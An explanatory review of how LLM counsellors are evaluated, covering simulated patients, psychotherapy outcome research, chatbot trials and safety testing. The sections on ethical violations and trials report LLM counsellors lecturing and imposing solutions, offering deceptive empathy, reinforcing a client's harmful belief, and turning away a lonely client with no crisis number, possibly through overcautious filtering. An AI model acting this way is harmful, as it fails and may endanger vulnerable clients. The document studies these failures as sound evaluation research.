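The human patients in this comparison weren't receiving treatment either. Their conversations were acted or crowdsourced, because real clinical data are private. PSI-Bench therefore found that simulated patients recover faster than people imitating patients. Real patients might recover more slowly still, but PSI-Bench can't show this. The human patients also talked to different counsellors than the simulated ones did, and an LLM counsellor that hurries towards solutions might make the patient recover faster. The results held with a second LLM counsellor,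 but Hoang and colleagues didn't try a human one, so they can't fully separate the patient's behaviour from the counsellor's.

When 20 mental health professionals compared the simulators in pairs, their preferences agreed closely with PSI-Bench's ranking (0.82, where 1 is perfect). How a model is instructed could matter more than its size, so a more capable model won't necessarily make a more realistic client.

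A client who improves quickly makes a counsellor look better on any measure based on the client's speech, such as the share of change talk. The same client could make the model look worse on BOLT's measures, because a client who is ready to act by the fourth turn gives the counsellor a good reason to start planning, and BOLT classes frequent planning as undesirable. An over-eager client may partly explain why GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2 seem to plan more in full conversations than in single replies, but it can't explain why even their single replies contain far more planning than human counsellors' turns.

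Two studies from autumn 2026 asked clinicians to judge simulated patients built for practising diagnosis. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), two psychology experts interviewed 60 simulated patients, based on 30 psychiatric cases with two versions of each. In the basic version, the model received the case notes and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, it received a structured profile that listed which facts the patient would volunteer, mention only if asked, or hold back at first. The experts didn't know which version they were talking to.

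They judged that the basic patients disclosed too much in 11 of 30 interviews and the structured patients in three of 30. They noted artificial expression in 12 of the basic interviews and two of the structured ones. Authenticity averaged 3.47 out of 5 for the basic patients and 4.50 for the structured ones. BOLT's client is more like the basic version, since GPT-4 receives a source text and a role but no rules about what to reveal when. It probably also discloses too readily, though nobody has tested it this way.

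*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) controls disclosure more strictly. Its system first identifies which item in the patient's hidden profile a question is about, then passes only that item to the model that writes the answer. If the question matches nothing, the patient expresses uncertainty or says the symptom is absent. Three clinical psychologists read 46 of the conversations and gave them an average of 4.65 out of 5 for realism.

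This design suits a test of diagnostic questions, but it would work poorly for testing an MI counsellor. A remark such as "That sounds like a hard year" isn't about any particular symptom, so the simulated patient would have little to say in reply, whereas a real client might respond with the most important thing in the session. A simulated client can be too reserved or too open, and either fault changes which counsellor looks best.

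High realism ratings are also hard to interpret without real patients in the same test. Mohammadi and colleagues say their results don't establish that the simulated patients are equivalent to real ones. In a stricter test, clinicians would read a mix of transcripts from real and simulated patients and try to tell them apart.

### Comparisons that survive the staging

Shin and colleagues ran the same five interviewing models with two language models playing the patient. The table shows the average number of replies the patient gave before the interviewer settled on a diagnosis.

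| Interviewing model | Patient played by GPT-5.6 Terra | Patient played by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 18.9 |

All five interviewers needed fewer replies when Gemini played the patient (GPT-5.4 needed 30% fewer), but their ranking stayed the same. Similarly, the vets scored lower with real clients, but their ranking mostly held. A staged client therefore seems better for comparing counsellors with each other than for measuring how any of them behaves in absolute terms, provided they all meet the same client.

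In BOLT's full conversations, the human counsellors talked to people who were mostly acting, while the models talked to GPT-4 imitating those people. The comparison would be fairer if human counsellors chatted by text with the same simulated client. Even then, an unrealistic client might affect the two sides differently, because a client who welcomes every suggestion favours whichever counsellor makes the most suggestions.

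BOLT's single replies come close to a fair comparison because the therapist and the model respond to the same client message. In these replies, GPT-4 offers solutions far more often than therapists do in either the good or the bad sessions, whether or not the supplement's columns are swapped. Acted clients can't easily explain this difference, since the client is the same for both. Comparing only the first reply in each session would also rule out repeated suggestions as a cause, because the model would not yet have given any advice.

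It is still unknown whether LLM counsellors change as much as the vets did between simulated and real clients. A model isn't distracted by a noisy barn or by years of habit with a particular farmer, so it might do as well with real clients as with simulated ones, in which case staged comparisons would underrate it relative to humans. Or it might do worse with real clients who are vague, contradict themselves or stop replying. To find out, researchers would have to score the same LLM counsellor with both kinds of client. The Toronto team behind MIBot could do this, because it has already tried its chatbot on both simulated and real smokers.

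## Whether session behaviour predicts benefit or harm to clients

The fifth premise is that counsellors who behave like those in good sessions help their clients more. BOLT can't test this, but psychotherapy researchers have scored many human therapists' sessions and checked whether the clients of higher-scoring therapists did better.

### How well scores predict outcomes

Most of these studies report a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, therapists' scores are no help in predicting how their clients will fare, and at 1 they predict it perfectly. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes that goes along with the scores, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of it. Other studies report *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people vary. For two groups of equal size,

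*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²).

A correlation of 0.10 is therefore the same size as a *d* of 0.20, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies of face-to-face therapy with adults. It also summarises two earlier meta-analyses, one by Webb and colleagues (2010) and one by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) that covered seven CBT studies. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) pooled 35 studies of children and adolescents.

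The last column of the table uses each correlation to estimate what percentage of clients would do better than the typical client if their therapist scored in the top half. This assumes that scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve. If they were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

| What raters scored | Meta-analysis | *r* | *d* | Clients who do better than typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.04 | 51% |
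| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.12 | 52% |
| Adherence, young clients | Collyer and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.19 | 53% |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.14 | 52% |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.35 | 55% |
| Competence, young clients | Collyer and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Competence in CBT | Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.49 | 58% |
| Competence in CBT for depression | Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.82 | 62% |

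How closely therapists follow their method barely predicts how their adult clients fare. The link is statistically clear for young clients but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their outcomes. Therapists' competence predicts outcomes better, especially in CBT for depression.

BOLT's counts are closer to measuring adherence than competence. Power and colleagues suggest that results from the 1980s and 1990s may be weak partly because some of those studies counted specific actions instead of using a validated scale. Power and colleagues also excluded therapy by phone or internet, so their figures may not apply to text-based counselling.

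Single studies disagree even more than the meta-analyses. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) had pairs of raters score therapists' competence in two sessions for each of 34 patients. Their statistical model explained 48% of the variation in improvement, nearly all of it through competence. Good pacing and interpersonal skill were clearly associated with improvement, but the link for setting an agenda, which is easy to count, could have been due to chance. The 48% may be far too high because the study had so few patients and only ten therapists.

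Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, found no link between outcomes and either adherence or competence among 85 patients at two Stockholm clinics. Most of the therapists were competent, and on average their patients improved a great deal. However, the observers heard only one session per patient, and the team measured competence in role-plays with someone trained to play a patient. Bergvall and colleagues cite evidence that such role-plays are a valid test of competence and are comparable to real sessions for judging adherence to CBT, but the studies of MI clinicians found a much weaker match between role-plays and real sessions.

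### Why a weak correlation can hide a real effect

Trials usually select, train and supervise their therapists, so they contain few bad ones. A narrow range of skill lowers the correlation. Suppose competence and outcome correlate at 0.40 among all practising therapists, and a trial halves the spread of competence. The correlation in the trial would be

0.40 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.40² + 0.40² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.21.

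Unreliable ratings lower the correlation further. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.59, as in the original study of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, and the outcome questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, the 0.21 becomes 0.21 × √(0.59 × 0.85) ≈ 0.15. That is close to the 0.17 in Power and colleagues' analysis, so their result is compatible with a fairly strong true link, but the link could also be weak, because nobody knows how much the trials narrowed the range.

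Good therapists also adapt to their clients, which can hide the benefit of what they do. Suppose one smoker has nearly quit and another has relapsed after his brother's death. A good counsellor will use more reflections with the second, who will probably still do worse. Across her clients, more reflections would be associated with worse outcomes, even if every reflection helped. Cooperative clients can create a bias in the opposite direction, because they make a therapist look skilful and would probably have improved anyway.

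A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can miss other patterns. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no straight-line effect of competence on outcomes, although clients of the most competent 10% of therapists did best and clients of the least competent 10% did worst. Collyer and colleagues cite a review suggesting that benefits level off once therapists deliver about 60–80% of what a programme prescribes. If the benefit of reflections levels off in the same way, the models' very high shares of complex reflections may not help clients any further.

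These studies also can't rule out that GPT-4 offers too many solutions. A habit that makes little difference at the rates normal among human therapists could still do harm at much higher rates.

### The working alliance and differences between therapists

The working alliance, which BOLT does not measure, predicts outcomes better than adherence does, and in most analyses better than competence. Fluckiger, Wampold and Horvath (2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy, equivalent to a *d* of 0.58.

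A strong alliance might help clients improve, or improving might make clients feel warmer towards their therapist. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) examined which came first in 86 people receiving online treatment. A stronger alliance preceded a small drop in symptoms, but milder symptoms did not precede a stronger alliance. This is only weak evidence for the first explanation, because the result would not stay statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

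Some therapists also get consistently better results than others. Power and colleagues write that this probably has more to do with interpersonal skills and attitudes than with technique. When they pooled only the studies that accounted for differences between therapists, the correlation between competence and outcome fell from 0.17 to 0.03. But this analysis had only 517 patients, and its margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so it doesn't rule out a correlation of 0.17.

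Tschuschke (2014) compared eight kinds of therapy and found that 50–73% of what therapists did was common to all eight. Techniques specific to the therapist's own method made up 4–28%. Neither the kind of therapy nor how closely therapists followed it predicted outcomes, but professional experience did. If experienced therapists do something that helps clients, the codes for any single method may miss much of it.

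### From MI behaviours to changed habits

The evidence on MI is mixed. Collyer and colleagues cite a study of 75 young cannabis users who each had one MI session, in which a more competent counsellor made quitting more likely. Power and colleagues found that in addiction treatment, where counsellors often use MI, higher competence went with worse outcomes on average. Their figure isn't specific to MI, and the same pattern could appear if counsellors work harder with clients in more trouble.

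MI theory gives a reason to expect only a weak link between the number of reflections in a session and quitting. On the technical account, reflections draw out change talk, and change talk leads to action. If the correlation were 0.3 at each step and reflections affected action only through change talk, the correlation between reflections and action would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The number of reflections would then be a poor predictor of which clients quit, even though both steps were real.

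Change talk is one step closer to the outcome than the counsellor's behaviour, which is a reason to measure it, as MISC does and BOLT partly does. MIBot's smokers felt more confident about quitting a week after their chat, but neither that confidence nor saying they want to quit shows that smokers have quit.

### Predicting results from the text of sessions

Researchers can score far more sessions with language models than with human raters. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) applied them to about 2,000 hours of real therapy, with 1,573 sessions and 37 clients in the main analysis. After a more empathic turn from the therapist, clients revealed slightly more about themselves and expressed more sadness and anxiety. A one standard deviation increase in empathy went with increases of 0.09 standard deviations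 in disclosure and 0.12 in these emotions. Exploratory questions were followed by similar changes, but rapport in the previous session did not predict how much clients disclosed.

These results show how clients respond in their next turn, not whether their health improves. More sadness in a session might be a step towards recovery or a sign that the session is going badly. The analysis also doesn't adjust for what the client had just said. A client describing a death will probably get an empathic reply and then keep describing the death, which would produce the same pattern even if empathy had no effect.

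*Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to rate how engaged patients were in 1,131 sessions at a German clinic. More engaged patients had fewer symptoms at the 25th session, with a correlation of −0.30. That is stronger than most results for therapists' behaviour, but it concerns patients' engagement. A therapist may help a patient to engage, but people who are less ill may also find it easier to engage.

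The text of a conversation is a poor guide to which clients it failed to help. *Towards Understanding Counseling Conversations* (Lee, Goldwasser and Schwab Reese, 2024) studied chats with a US child abuse hotline. When asked afterwards whether they felt more positive, about 16% of users answered "not at all". ChatGPT identified only a quarter of these users from the chats. The paper's best system, which also used information about the counsellors' strategies and summaries of each chat, identified about half.

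Newer models may do better than this 2023 version of ChatGPT, but part of the problem is that the chats can be misleading. Lee and colleagues note that people often thank the counsellor and then report feeling no better, so a human judge who reads only the transcript could make the same mistake. A program that assumed the hotline had helped everyone would be right 84% of the time, but it wouldn't identify anyone the hotline had failed to help.

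### Trials of LLM counsellors

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance and measures how they fare, so researchers don't have to infer benefit from the text. The first trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot tested Therabot, from Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder took part and their symptoms improved significantly. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not human therapists, so it can't show that chatbots work as well as human clinicians, or better, as MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) took the research to suggest.

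Other trials suggest that chatbots help with some problems more than others. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pooled trials and found that users' depression improved more than control groups' did (*d* = 0.40, ten studies), but their anxiety did not (eight studies). Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This design can show whether a specialised chatbot is better than a general one, but not how either compares with a therapist.

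Three trials from 2026 do include human therapists. In one, distressed university students used an AI platform for 12 weeks or attended group therapy in person. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that the AI group ended with less anxiety. The trial's paper, *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), reports that students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also improved more. But each member of a therapy group gets only part of the therapist's attention, so the trial is weak evidence about how the AI compares with individual therapy.

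The second trial also scored its transcripts. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes how Limbic, a mental health AI company, gave 227 people with depression or anxiety one session of CBT by text with a language model, the same model plus Limbic's "cognitive layer", or one of six licensed therapists. Raters who didn't know which was which gave the model with the cognitive layer the highest scores. The scores measure how well CBT was delivered in a single session, and the link between such scores and recovery is in question. Six therapists working by text are also a narrow sample of human therapy.

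Hlynsson and colleagues ran the third trial, in which 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety were due to follow a nine-week online CBT programme. Of these, 88 received weekly written feedback from an OpenAI model and 88 from human therapists, most of them psychology students near the end of their training. Another 44 had the programme without feedback, and 43 were on a waiting list. A psychologist checked every AI message before sending it and made no changes.

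After treatment, the AI group scored 1.15 points worse than the human group on a 68-point scale of social anxiety (*d* = 0.10), with a margin of error from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided in advance to count the AI as no worse than humans only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points, and they could not. They stopped the trial early, at 263 of a planned 480 people, and only 48 people in each group completed the final questionnaire.

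People without feedback did about as well as people with it, and the treatment groups combined scored almost 14 points better than people on the waiting list. The programme itself may have produced most of the improvement, in which case people would have improved nearly as much with poor feedback as with excellent feedback. The team measured symptoms and alliance by questionnaire but did not rate the messages' quality, so the trial can't show whether better messages led to better results.

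The trial also gives some evidence on whether a reply helps less when the client thinks a machine wrote it. Hlynsson and colleagues told half of the people receiving feedback the truth about its source and misled the other half. Before treatment, 74% of those screened found the idea of human feedback more credible. The stated source made no detectable difference to people's symptoms or to the alliance, but many doubted what they were told, and the groups were small.

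If a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome applied here, a therapist one standard deviation more competent than average would improve a client's score by about two points. A trial with a margin of error of nearly five points in each direction would probably miss a difference that small.

Researchers could test BOLT's conclusion more directly by randomly assigning clients to two versions of the same model, one instructed to offer solutions freely and the other to hold back, and following their symptoms for several months. Random assignment would remove the problem of therapists adapting to harder clients. The trial would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.

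### Harms that an average hides

Average ratings can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose a client mentions suicide in one session out of 200, and the model handles it as badly as possible. If raters give that session 1 out of 5 and the other 199 sessions 4.5, the average is 4.48. Average symptom change can hide harm in the same way. If 95 people improve by six points and five get worse by 15, the group improves by nearly five points on average.

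Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk. Hlynsson and colleagues left out anyone with a significant risk of suicide or severe depression, which is sensible when testing something new. After treatment, 11 participants nevertheless reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire about negative effects. The team recorded no serious harm that it attributed to the programme.

Staff may also step in before a chatbot's mistake harms a client. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a company blog post that gets the Therabot trial's date wrong, says that staff intervened 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct the chatbot. If so, the trial tested Therabot under staff supervision, and the results may not hold for a chatbot that someone uses alone.

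A trial with no disasters can't rule out a fairly high rate of them. If an event doesn't occur among *n* people, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 106 people, that is 2.8%, or 28,000 in a million users.

BOLT is even less able to detect such failures, because it has no code for recognising a crisis. If GPT-4 gave a suicidal client the number of a crisis line, BOLT would probably label this problem-solving and count it against the model.

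### Ethical violations that practitioners found

In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures. For 18 months, the Brown University team followed seven peer counsellors trained in CBT techniques as they wrote instructions to make language models act as CBT counsellors. The peer counsellors played the client in 110 test sessions and discussed the results every week. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 further sessions, in which a model replied as the counsellor to clients' messages from public transcripts.

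The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation and grouped them under five themes:

| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the client's situation | Labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking" |
| Poor collaboration | Lecturing the client and imposing solutions |
| Deceptive empathy | Saying "I understand" when no one is there to understand |
| Unfair discrimination | Giving Western advice about independence to someone worried about their duty to their family |
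| Poor handling of crises | Ending the conversation when the client is in distress |

The second theme supports BOLT's finding that LLM counsellors offer too many solutions. One psychologist said that the clients' sessions felt more like lectures than therapy, and a peer counsellor complained that the model kept offering advice that nobody needed. These practitioners worked with several GPT, Llama and Claude models and did not use BOLT's codes, so the finding isn't just a product of how BOLT counts solutions.

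BOLT would miss some of the more serious failures, or even count them as good behaviour. One client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The model replied that she had shared "a very significant pain" and repeated the belief back to her. All three psychologists thought that this reinforced a harmful belief and that the model should have challenged it. BOLT would probably code the reply as a reflection on emotions, and it treats frequent reflections as desirable. Some therapists might defend the reply as a first step before questioning the belief, but the code wouldn't show whether the model later questioned it.

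In another session, a client wrote that they were lonely and that it was too depressing. The model replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted, but gave no crisis number. One psychologist pointed out that this client had been talking about rejection and the model had rejected them again. A safety filter meant to block dangerous replies might have produced this one, so caution can also fail a client.

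The study shows that these failures happen, but it gives no rate for each violation, and no human counsellors went through the same review. The models are also old, the newest dating from 2024. Whether some of the behaviours count as violations depends on a moral view. If any "I understand" from a machine is deceptive, nearly every LLM counsellor commits a violation in nearly every session, whether or not the client minds. Failing to help a suicidal client is much less open to dispute and more urgent to test.

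### What a safety test has to add

A safety test has to create dangerous moments, because ordinary conversations contain too few of them. Simulated clients should mention suicide, abuse, psychosis and stopping medication, sometimes openly and sometimes in a passing remark 40 turns into a conversation about work. Testers should write many versions of each situation and run each version repeatedly, because a model can answer the same message well one time and badly the next.

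Clinicians should decide beforehand what an acceptable reply must do in each situation. If a client hints at suicide, the counsellor might have to ask about it directly, stay in the conversation and offer a way to reach a person. The test should also include clients who are sad but in no danger, to catch models that turn them away. Researchers should report failures by type and severity rather than include them in a skill score, because skill and safety can move in opposite directions. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on its skill scores, it became less safe.

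By the same 3/*n* rule, a model has to pass about 300 independent tests without a failure to show that it fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show less than 0.1%. Near-copies of the same message don't count as independent. Trained human counsellors should face the same situations, because they miss warning signs too. A model's 1% failure rate would be better than theirs if they fail 5% of the time, but worse if they fail 0.1% of the time.

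Simulated crises can't show what happens to a real person afterwards. Developers would also need to follow up users, including those who stop using the chatbot, and count how many get worse as well as measure the average improvement. People who drop out are easy to lose track of, and some may have left because the chatbot failed them.
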